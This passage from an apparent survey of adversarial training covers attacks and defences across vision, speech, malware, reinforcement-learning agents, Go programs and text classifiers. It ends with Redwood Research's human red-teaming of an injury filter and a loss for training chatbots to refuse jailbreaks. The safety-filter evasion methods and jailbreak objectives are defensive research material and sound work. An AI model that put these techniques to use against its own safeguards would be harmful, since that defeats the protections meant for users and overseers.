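In model inversion, another privacy attack, an attacker uses the model to reconstruct what a class looks like, such as the face of a person that a face-recognition network can identify. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) argues that the attack's success depends on robust features and not on memorization.

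In one experiment, networks trained on face photographs with shuffled labels could fit the data only by memorizing it. They reached more than 99% training accuracy, but model inversion failed. Membership inference would be almost trivial here for anyone who knew the shuffled labels, so a model can be very weak against one privacy attack and resist another.

Their main experiment reverses adversarial training. It perturbs a photograph of one person until the network recognizes someone else, then adds a training term that rewards the network for naming that second person. This encourages the network to use non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that people can't see and tiny perturbations can change. Torp and colleagues trained ten networks, half with this term. A separate face-recognition network identified the right person in 84% of reconstructions from the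 networks trained without the term and 6.5% from those trained with it. In their main comparison, clean accuracy was 93.9% with this method and 95.8% with ordinary training.

This is good evidence that making features less robust hinders reconstruction. It is weaker evidence about standard adversarial training, because the main comparisons include no adversarially trained network and every network tested had 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Torp and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Mejia and colleagues, who found in 2019 that adversarial training made low-resolution inversion attacks succeed where they had previously failed. Unlike most of the membership leak, the inversion risk seems to come from robustness itself, so reducing overfitting may not remove it.

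### Gradients that people can read

Inversion attacks use gradients to adjust an image until it resembles a class, and a robust network's gradients are unusually helpful for this. An ordinary network's loss gradient with respect to the pixels looks like noise when displayed as an image. Tsipras and colleagues showed in 2018 that an adversarially trained network's gradient tends to trace edges and other visible parts of the object.

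A linear classifier shows why adversarial training makes gradients more readable. The gradient of its score with respect to the input is its list of weights. Ordinary training gives weight to thousands of faint features, while adversarial training drops those that the attack can reverse. In photographs, the remaining features are more likely to be outlines and parts that people also use. A readable gradient still does not fully explain a deep network's prediction, because it describes only how the score responds to small changes around one image.

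Tests of shape and texture support the same conclusion. A network shown a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant can classify it by either shape or texture. Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. Adversarially trained networks also scored higher on sketches, silhouettes and other unusual renderings, partly because the study divides accuracy on these images by clean accuracy. A network with lower clean accuracy can therefore get a higher score without classifying more sketches correctly.

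Robust features can also be useful for new tasks. In transfer learning, developers take a network trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and adapt it to another dataset, either by training only a new final layer or by fine-tuning all the weights. In 2020, Salman and colleagues compared ordinary ImageNet networks with ones adversarially trained at various ℓ2 budgets, on twelve other image-classification datasets. The robust networks often transferred better, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. Among equally robust networks, higher ImageNet accuracy still tended to improve transfer. The best budget for transfer varied between datasets, so developers have to tune it for the new task, and the network they choose may not be the one that best resists attacks.

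## Adversarial training for detection, speech, malware and game-playing agents

Image classification is an easy case for adversarial training. The model makes one prediction per picture, a cap on pixel changes defines which attacks are allowed, and a few gradient steps find a harmful perturbation. Other tasks need a different loss, a different limit on the attacker or a different way to search for perturbations, and using the image method unchanged often fails.

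### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names its class. Training minimizes the sum of a classification loss and a location loss, and an attacker can try to raise either. Zhang and Wang (2019) found in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* that an attack on one loss usually harms the other task too, because the two tasks share most of the network's layers. But the pixel gradients of the two losses differ in size and often in direction.

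Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is +1 for the classification loss and −3 for the location loss. The gradient of the total loss is −2, so an attack on the total loss lowers the pixel value, which makes the object easier to classify. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) adds that neither loss has an upper limit, so one of them can grow large enough to dominate the search for an attack.

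Zhang and Wang therefore compute a one-step attack on each loss separately and train on whichever gives the higher total loss. They tested this on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without false alarms:

| Loss attacked in training | Clean | Classification attack | Location attack |
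|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Classification | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Location | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Total | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Worse of two separate attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Attacking the total loss, which directly copies the method used for classification, gave the lowest clean score. Separating the attacks raised the clean score by 9.3 points and the score under classification attacks by 10.8. The resulting detector scored 28.5 and 44.9 under two published attacks, compared with 0.3 and 6.6 for the ordinary detector, but its clean score was a third lower. The robust detectors' scores stayed fairly stable as the number of attack steps grew, which is some evidence that they avoided the collapse that one-step training can cause.

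The same conflict appears when the aim is clean accuracy. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) adapts AdvProp to object detectors. Attacking the total loss did no better than attacking the classification loss alone, so this method also computes two attacks and keeps one.

### Segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so an attacker trying to ruin the whole output has to change more than 100,000 predictions with one perturbation. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) explains why the usual attack on the cross-entropy loss does this badly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is p_y − 1, where p_y is the probability of that class. A pixel that is already wrong, with p_y = 0.01, has a gradient of −0.99, while a pixel that is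 still right, with p_y = 0.9, has a gradient of −0.1. Pixels that are already misclassified therefore contribute most of the gradient that the attack follows.

Croce and colleagues combined three attacks that avoid this. One ignores pixels that are already misclassified, and another also gives rare classes more weight. The third uses a loss whose gradient shrinks as a prediction gets worse. Each attack runs for 300 steps, starting with twice the allowed budget and reducing it in stages. On one robust model at 12/255, the three attacks together left 28.1% of pixels correct, compared with 56.6% for an earlier attack. They also reduced the accuracy of a published adversarially trained model to 0.0% at 8/255. The set contains no black-box attack, so it could still overestimate the robustness of models with masked gradients.

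A weak attack is just as misleading inside training. Croce and colleagues trained the same segmentation network on PASCAL VOC at 4/255, starting from either an ordinary or an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. These are the shares of pixels classified correctly:

| Starting network | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
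| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1% | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8% | 88.6% | 71.5% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% |

Training with two attack steps for 50 epochs is enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust, but here it produced almost no robustness. The network's clean accuracy, 93.4%, equals that of a network trained without attacks, as one would expect if the perturbations were too weak to matter. Starting from a robust classifier fixed the problem and matched the results of ordinary initialization with six times as many epochs. This comparison excludes the training of the robust classifier, but developers can download one.

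Croce and colleagues found that training with the stronger attack losses gave no improvement over cross-entropy. Pixel accuracy makes the results look better than they are, because large regions dominate it. On ADE20K, a harder dataset, their best model classified 55.5% of pixels correctly at 4/255, but its mean intersection over union was only 17.2%, down from 31.7% on clean images. This metric divides the overlap of the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages over classes.

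### Speech

Limiting how much a sound wave changes does not reliably limit what people notice. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called auditory masking, so the same noise can be inaudible during a drumbeat and obvious in a pause. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) computes hearing thresholds for each recording, as MP3 compression does, and uses them to hide the perturbation.

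The budget then varies with time and frequency. If the threshold is 40 decibels beside a loud tone and 20 decibels in a quiet passage, the attacker can use ten times the amplitude beside the tone. In adversarial training, the inner attack would have to compute these limits for each training recording and keep the perturbation within the limit at every time and frequency.

Attacks within such limits are very effective. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) reports making a recognizer transcribe whole sentences of the attacker's choice with a 100% success rate, using changes that a listening study confirmed were imperceptible. The paper's other examples still worked with simulated room echoes, but did not fully work when played through the air.

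*Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) uses the limits of human hearing, rather than adversarial training, to defend a speech recognizer. It removes sounds that people can't hear from the input and trains the recognizer on what remains. An attacker can still cause errors, but only with audible changes, and the examples from an adaptive attack were clearly audible. The defence doesn't help when a device acts on a recording that nobody hears.

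### Malware

A malware detector typically converts a program into a list of features, such as its size and the system functions it uses. PGD can alter these features freely, but the result may not correspond to any program. For example, it might remove a function that the malware needs to run. A real attacker has to alter the program itself and keep it working, which changes many features together and leaves others fixed.

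*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested whether the easier feature attacks are good enough for training. An ordinary detector correctly classified 76.25% of test examples produced by the realistic attack, AIMED. Retraining on PGD examples raised this accuracy only to 76.83%. Retraining on examples from two other feature attacks, MoEvA2 and U-MoEvA2, lowered it to 75.75% and 75.35%, even though some of those examples obeyed validity rules. Retraining on AIMED examples raised it to 95.24% and raised clean accuracy from 90.60% to 91.20%.

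AIMED produced both the training and the test examples for the last result, so the robustness may not carry over to other malware attacks, as in the earlier study of drift-adaptive detectors. Realistic training examples therefore seem necessary but not sufficient for robust malware detection.

### Adversaries that push, and adversaries that deceive

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to raise the total reward. Errors accumulate over time, so an attack that gives the robot a 1% chance of falling at each step gives it a 63% chance of falling within 100 steps.

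In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto and colleagues introduced an adversary that applies forces to a simulated robot. They wanted robots trained in simulation to work in the real world, and they treated errors in the simulation as extra forces. Suppose a simulated robot weighs 10 kilograms and the real one weighs 11. To accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the real robot needs 22 newtons instead of 20. To the agent, this is the same as a force of 2 newtons pushing back on the simulated robot.

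The agent's policy π and the adversary's policy ν play a zero-sum game,

max_π min_ν E[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t, f_t) ],

where s_t is the state at time t, a_t is the agent's action, f_t is the adversary's force and r is the agent's reward. Training alternates between the two:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the simulation, and update the agent to raise the total reward.
2. Hold the agent fixed, run the simulation again, and update the adversary to lower that reward.
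3. Repeat both steps, each time starting from the latest policies.

The adversary here is a trained network that keeps what it learned in earlier rounds, whereas PGD starts a new search for each image. On five simulated tasks, including walking and hopping, Pinto and colleagues reported more stable training, better performance when test conditions differed from training, and higher rewards even when tested without the adversary.

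*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports that later work found instability even in simple linear systems. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), one cause is that the adversary can learn faster than the agent and apply forces too strong for the agent to learn from. The paper's remedy keeps the agent's reward unchanged and bases the adversary's objective on the ratio of the cost it causes to the disturbance it applies. Under such a ratio, a force of 1 that causes a cost of 5 scores higher than a force of 10 that causes a cost of 20.

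Training against one adversary can also make an agent too specialized. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to lean against a steady wind and may become unstable when the wind stops. New adversaries could exploit policies trained against a single adversary, while policies trained against a population of adversaries were robust to new ones.

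Other adversaries interfere with the agent's actions. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) distinguishes adversaries that occasionally replace an action from those that constantly perturb actions. *Taming the Adversary* notes that interfering with actions limits the adversary's influence by design, but suits uncertain actions better than lasting disturbances such as an incorrect mass.

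An adversary can also falsify what the agent observes without changing the environment itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2020) formalized this as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In state s, the adversary shows the agent an altered observation ν(s) from an allowed set B(s). The agent chooses its action from π(ν(s)), but the next state and the reward depend on the true s. For example, if a robot is 50 centimetres from a ledge but its sensor reads 60, it may move forward 55 centimetres and go over the edge.

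Zhang and colleagues found that copying adversarial training from classification was ineffective on many of these tasks. One difficulty is that a training image has a correct label, while nobody supplies the correct action for each observation. They instead penalize the policy for changing under attack,

max_{ŝ∈B(s)} D(π(s), π(ŝ)),

where D measures the difference between two choices of action. TRADES does much the same with class probabilities. The penalty significantly improved three common training algorithms under strong white-box attacks, and in a number of environments it also raised rewards without an attack.

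The penalty treats each time step separately, but an adversary might cause an error that is harmless at first and leads to a fall later. Finding the best such attack against a fixed agent is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, so *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains the observation adversary as a second agent.

### Opponents and partners

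In games, an adversary needs no special access, because it can attack an agent by playing bad or unusual moves. Self-play, in which an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself, leaves many such moves unexplored. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested a self-play policy for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The policy earned a reward of 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses.

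A partner in a cooperative game can always ruin the score by refusing to cooperate, which would reveal nothing about the policy. The method therefore searches only for rational partners, whose play would make sense with some teammate. Adversarial training with these partners made policies more robust.

Go, in which two players surround territory and capture stones, is a harder test because the best programs are far stronger than people. KataGo, the strongest open-source program when the attacks began, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The positions it examines for each move are called visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

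*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones and captures it. KataGo's network does not detect the danger, while a person would capture the small group first. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, and 72% when it used 10 million.

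Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They considered Go a favourable case for defence because the attacker has few legal moves, the known attack is easy to explain to a beginner, and playing well against attackers shouldn't conflict with playing well in general. Their attackers could run the victim's network on any position but not see its weights or gradients. Each attacker learned by playing a frozen copy of the victim that used little search at first and more later.

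KataGo's developer had already begun the simplest defence in December 2022, starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The original attacker stopped working, but new ones succeeded. One beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. A new cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

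The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data, and by May 2024 the attacks' win rates had fallen to 0% and 3%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an older cyclic attacker for 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). The fine-tuned attacker won 75% of games against the updated network at 4,096 visits.

The second defence alternated between training the victim and training a new attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and a new attacker then trained against the improved victim. The victims quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker they trained on, and also beat the earlier attackers. But the attacker from the ninth round still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

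Two attackers with no access to the earlier rounds won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits, so the repeated training made attacks harder to scale to higher visit counts. All the attackers in these experiments used some form of the cyclic attack. People can barely tell the variations apart, yet what the victims learned about one did not carry over smoothly to the next.

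The last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its judgement from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer. The new program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. A fine-tuned cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at twice that search, so convolution alone can't explain the weakness. The main results were:

| Defence | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as share of victim's |
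|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

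The last column is easy to misread. The victim from the nine rounds took 28,296 GPU-days to train in total, but KataGo had used 21,681 of these to learn Go before the defence began. The new attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are 5% of the total but about 21% of what the defence added. The transformer's attacker seems to need a lot of compute only because the transformer trained for 563 GPU-days, and adapting the old attacker to it took about 409.

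Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as many. The bottleneck is therefore finding new attacks, which takes far more compute than blocking known ones. A victim can also look safer than it is when the search for attacks stalls. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly, but the ninth-round attacker beat all the victims they had faced. Tseng and colleagues suggest generating varied attacks with less compute, using training methods that maintain many strategies, and updating defences while an attacker is still learning.

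The repeated training also seems to have weakened ordinary play somewhat, despite the hope that Go would avoid this trade-off. When both networks used 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim.

Network design may still help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network mixing convolution and transformer layers was more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions, though still vulnerable. KataGo has since released transformer networks too. The Go-analysis service AI Sensei reports much stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. But KataGo was already strong against normal opponents, so these gains don't show that the new networks are more robust to adversarial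 ones.

In August 2026, Ke Jie, a holder of eight major Go titles who once lost to AlphaGo, said that people can now beat the best programs with chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the remark in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), without naming a program version or giving a game record. His claim fits Tseng and colleagues' finding that a human expert could reproduce several of their attacks, but it doesn't show how often the newest networks lose.

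## Text classifiers, word substitutions and human adversaries

As with malware, PGD on text can produce changes that no real attacker could make. To avoid this, some researchers between 2018 and 2022 replaced PGD with a search over synonyms, and others paid people to write inputs that fooled the model. The models they used were far weaker than today's, so the scores are outdated, but the comparisons between methods are still informative.

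### Why the image method fails on text

A gradient step on a word's embedding almost always ends at a point that doesn't match any word, so an attacker has to pick substitutes from a finite list of real words. The number of possible combinations of substitutions grows exponentially with the length of the text.

An attacker might be allowed to change the sentence "They made the best films" by replacing "made" with "delivered" or "produced", "best" with "better" or "finest", and "films" with "movies" or "pictures". Each of the three words then has three options, counting the original, so the sentence has 3³ = 27 versions. A text with 20 such words has about 3.5 billion. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted a median of 10³¹ allowed versions per review in IMDB, a collection of film reviews that models classify as positive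 or negative.

Text also has no equivalent of the 8/255 budget, within which an image nearly always keeps its label. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a review. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, found that a popular attack, TextFooler, had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a favourable sentence. A classifier that then labels the sentence negative is correct. A defence also cannot simply treat all synonyms as the same word. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its allowed substitutes, and those to their own substitutes, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

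Ivgi and Berant therefore used stricter rules for substitutions. A substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and separate models checked that it fit the context and kept the meaning. The attacker could change at most about 10% of the words. People labelled 98% of the original IMDB reviews correctly and 96% of the attacked ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a paragraph, their accuracy fell from 89% to 83.5%, so some of the successful attacks on BoolQ may have changed the meaning of the text.

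### Inner attacks for text

The fastest attacks use the gradient to rank real words. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a word's embedding e, then replacing the word with one whose embedding is e′ changes the loss by roughly gᵀ(e′ − e). Suppose the original word is "best", g = (2, −1), and e′ − e is (0.3, 0.1) for "better" and (0.1, −0.2) for "finest". The estimated increases are 0.5 and 0.4, so the attack picks "better". The estimate is rough because word embeddings can be far apart. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reported that its gradient-guided attack ran about 20 times as fast as earlier text attacks with similar success, which made it practical to use during training. The paper also reported that training with the attack significantly improved robustness. Ivgi and Berant point out that in models that split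 words into pieces, gradient-guided attacks can't swap words that have different numbers of pieces.

Other attacks test substitutions by running the model on each altered text. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) describes a greedy method that removes each word in turn to see how much the model relies on it, then replaces the most promising words first. A genetic search keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them. In tests by Jia and colleagues, a genetic search took more than three hours for 1,000 reviews. At that rate, attacking 20,000 training reviews once would take more than 60 hours.

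Ivgi and Berant's best-first search can return to a substitution it initially passed over. Suppose the best substitution lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.60 and the second best lowers it to 0.65. A greedy search continues only from the first, even if one more change after the second would lower the probability to 0.40 and flip the prediction. Best-first search keeps both and can return to the second if further changes after the first don't flip the prediction.

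They compared these searches with random substitutions and with FreeLB's perturbed embeddings. "Once" in the table means they attacked a finished model and retrained it on the results. "Every step" means they attacked the current model throughout training, as in adversarial training on images. SST-2 contains short sentences from film reviews. The scores are robust accuracies under two search attacks combined.

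| Training examples added | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1× |
| Perturbed embeddings (FreeLB) | 82.1% | 62.5% | 55.8% | 1.8× |
| Eight random versions of each text | 83.3% | 60.9% | 61.3% | 8× |
| Best-first search, once | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60× |
| TextFooler, every step | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 58× |
| Worst of many random versions, every step | 84.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 249× |
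| Best-first search, every step | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271× |

Attacking the current model matters most on long texts. On IMDB, it raised robust accuracy by almost 25 points over attacking once with the same search. An earlier experiment seems to have failed for the same reason. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), adding 1,000 adversarial reviews to the training set did not make the model more robust on test reviews, although the retrained model classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly. On SST-2, the choice of attack hardly matters, probably because the average sentence has only about 28 allowed versions.

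Perturbing embeddings helped, but unevenly across datasets. On IMDB it protected better than a one-off search and took a thirtieth of the training time, but on BoolQ it protected less than a few random substitutions. None of these methods reduced clean accuracy much, whereas adversarial training on images does. With best-first search at every step, clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points on SST-2 and rose on the other two datasets.

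The protection also worked against a genetic search that training had not used. Under that attack, the last model in the table kept 81.9% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 54.1% for ordinary training. But the genetic search chose from the same lists of synonyms as the search used in training. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) reports that training on examples from a genetic search did not protect a model against a search designed to produce more fluent text, although training on the fluent examples did help against the genetic search.

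### Proofs instead of searches

Jia and colleagues avoided the search by training on an upper bound of the worst-case loss. For each word, they took the smallest and largest value that any allowed substitute has in each position of the embedding. If three synonyms have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 in the first position, the interval is 0.1 to 0.4. They then calculated, layer by layer, how much values within these intervals could change the output. A 20-word text with three options for each word has about 3.5 billion versions, but this method needs only 20 sets of intervals to cover them.

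On IMDB, the best network had 75.0% accuracy under the genetic attack, and the proof covered 74.2% of reviews, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Under the same attack, the same architecture had 7.9% accuracy with ordinary training and 35.2% with four random versions of each review added to the training data. Robust training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

The method didn't scale to the models that were becoming standard in the field. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the intervals widen exponentially with depth and become useless for BERT, a transformer from 2018. That paper reports a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB with another method. All such proofs cover only the listed substitutions, but an attacker can also rephrase the sentence. Researchers are also still developing substitution attacks.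 *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports that a new genetic search reduced an existing classifier's accuracy more than other leading attacks did.

### People as the inner attack

A person can rewrite a whole sentence and judge whether its meaning has changed, which no synonym list can do. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used people this way for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Each round went as follows:

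1. A paid writer receives a short text and a target label, and writes a statement that fits the label but that the model should get wrong.
2. The writer sees the model's probabilities and keeps trying, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. Other people check the statements that fooled the model.
4. The researchers set aside some of the confirmed errors as a test set, train a stronger model on the rest of the data, and start again.

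One text explained that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. A writer claimed that melee weapons were good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model accepted the claim.

| Round | Model attacked | Training examples | Confirmed errors among statements written | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 18.3% | 73.8% |
| 2 | RoBERTa, several copies | 45,460 | 8.1% | 48.9% |
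| 3 | RoBERTa, trained on more data | 100,459 | 8.6% | 44.4% |

The last column gives the test accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, after training on all three rounds and on older datasets. It averaged 53.7%, compared with 31.1% for RoBERTa trained only on two standard datasets and 33% for guessing. The scores are low partly because the test sets were designed to contain only statements that had fooled a model. The third round added news, fiction and other genres to the Wikipedia texts, which were the only kind used in earlier rounds. On its Wikipedia texts, the error rate fell further, to 6.9%. The adversarial data changed accuracy on the two standard test sets by at most 0.2 points.

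*Dynabench* (2021) turned this procedure into an open platform, on the theory that collecting data against current models over several rounds would speed up progress. *Dynatask* (2022) lists some of the platform's uses, including a sentiment dataset from a Stanford team and a quiz-question project. The platform also provided the software for two experiments on whether adversarial data makes better training data than ordinary data.

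### One round or twenty

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned paid workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either with no model present or with a bonus for fooling one. They then trained models on equally large sets of each kind. Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial tests. On one such test, RoBERTa answered 21.9% of questions exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% after training on ordinary ones.

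The result usually reversed on questions from other sources. BERT did significantly better with ordinary training data on 9 of 12 outside datasets. On biomedical questions, it scored 35.1% with ordinary data and 30.3% with a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions. Training only on the questions that had fooled the model lowered the score further, to 23.5%. Writers attacking BERT also asked fewer questions about people and dates, which it may have handled well, and more that needed arithmetic.

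Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round of data collection was too few. They collected language inference data over 20 rounds, using just ten paragraphs. Separate groups of writers faced no model (which produced ordinary data), a fixed model or a model retrained after every round. Experts wrote the test statements without trying to fool any model. Training on ordinary data gave higher accuracy for the first four rounds, which agrees with Kaushik and colleagues. After 20 rounds, the retrained model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for that model.

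More rounds are a plausible explanation. Each retraining closes off old tricks, so writers have to find new ones, and the data gradually covers more of the task. The statements written against the retrained model were more varied and more complex than the ordinary ones. But the data written against the fixed model also outperformed ordinary data by the end, so retraining can't be the whole explanation.

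Wallace and colleagues also collected nearly 700 confirmed statements per paragraph, while one of Kaushik and colleagues' training sets had about three questions per passage. More importantly, the gain after 20 rounds was on new statements about the same ten paragraphs. On two outside test sets, all three kinds of data did about equally well. More rounds may therefore remove the harm that Kaushik and colleagues found, but there is no evidence here that they make a model more reliable on unfamiliar text.

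### A filter for descriptions of injury

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, had the more ambitious goal of building a system that almost never fails, even when people try to make it fail. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, they built a language model that continued fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier meant to reject any sentence that introduced an injury. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, including illness and death. They wanted to eliminate cases where an injury got past the classifier.

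They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Then they added examples from three attacks, removing an equal number of ordinary excerpts each time so that the amount of data stayed the same:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, aiming for excerpts that described an injury but got a low score from the classifier.
- GPT-3, a language model from 2020, paraphrased the handwritten examples. The researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the current classifier accepted, including harmless ones.
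- Contractors rewrote 4,904 more with a special editing tool. It highlighted the words with the largest gradients and, for any word they clicked, listed plausible replacements in order of how much each would lower the score.

The tool combined gradient guidance and word substitution with a person who checked the meaning. In one session, an attacker lowered the score of a passage about searching through dead bodies from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes.

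Training on these attacks doubled the average time that contractors using the tool needed to find an injury the filter missed, from 13 minutes to 26. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide (31 to 67 minutes). Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining weaknesses were old ones that training had missed.

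On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after. The estimated share of injuries among the sentences it let through went from 3.0 to 2.2 in 100,000, well within the margin of error. These rates were low mainly because the researchers set a very strict threshold, which also made the filter reject about a quarter of harmless excerpts. This barely affected the quality of the stories, because the generator could produce a replacement.

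Doubling the time an attacker needs is a modest gain when a single failure counts as a catastrophe. The doubling may also overstate the improvement, because the contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as a hint that a character's father had died. One of the researchers got the filter to accept a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly, after about an hour's work.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write attacks. They had no automatic way to tell whether a sentence really described an injury, so they rewarded the model for sentences on which two classifiers disagreed. These were often harmless sentences that one classifier had wrongly flagged, and the model's output became repetitive. Language models now do much of the attack writing that these studies paid people to do. They are easier to train when a program can check whether an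 attack worked, for instance by looking at whether an agent sent a forbidden email.

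## Training language models to refuse under attack

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and answer everything else. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Adversarial training aims to make models refuse even when given such prompts. An image classifier has one correct label per picture, but a chatbot can give any safe answer to a harmful request, however the attacker words it. A model that refused everything would be perfectly robust by this measure, so training also has to preserve the model's answers to harmless requests.

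### The loss

Each safety example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful response h and a refusal r. The model gives every possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). The inner attack looks for the alteration that makes the harmful response most likely,

δ* = argmax_{δ∈S} log p_θ(h | x + δ),

where S is the set of allowed alterations. Training then minimizes

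E[ −log p_θ(r | x + δ*) + log p_θ(h | x + δ*) ] + E[ −log p_θ(a | u) ].

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful response less likely. The last term, computed on ordinary requests u with good answers a, keeps the model useful. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) explains that without this term, a model can end up refusing every prompt.

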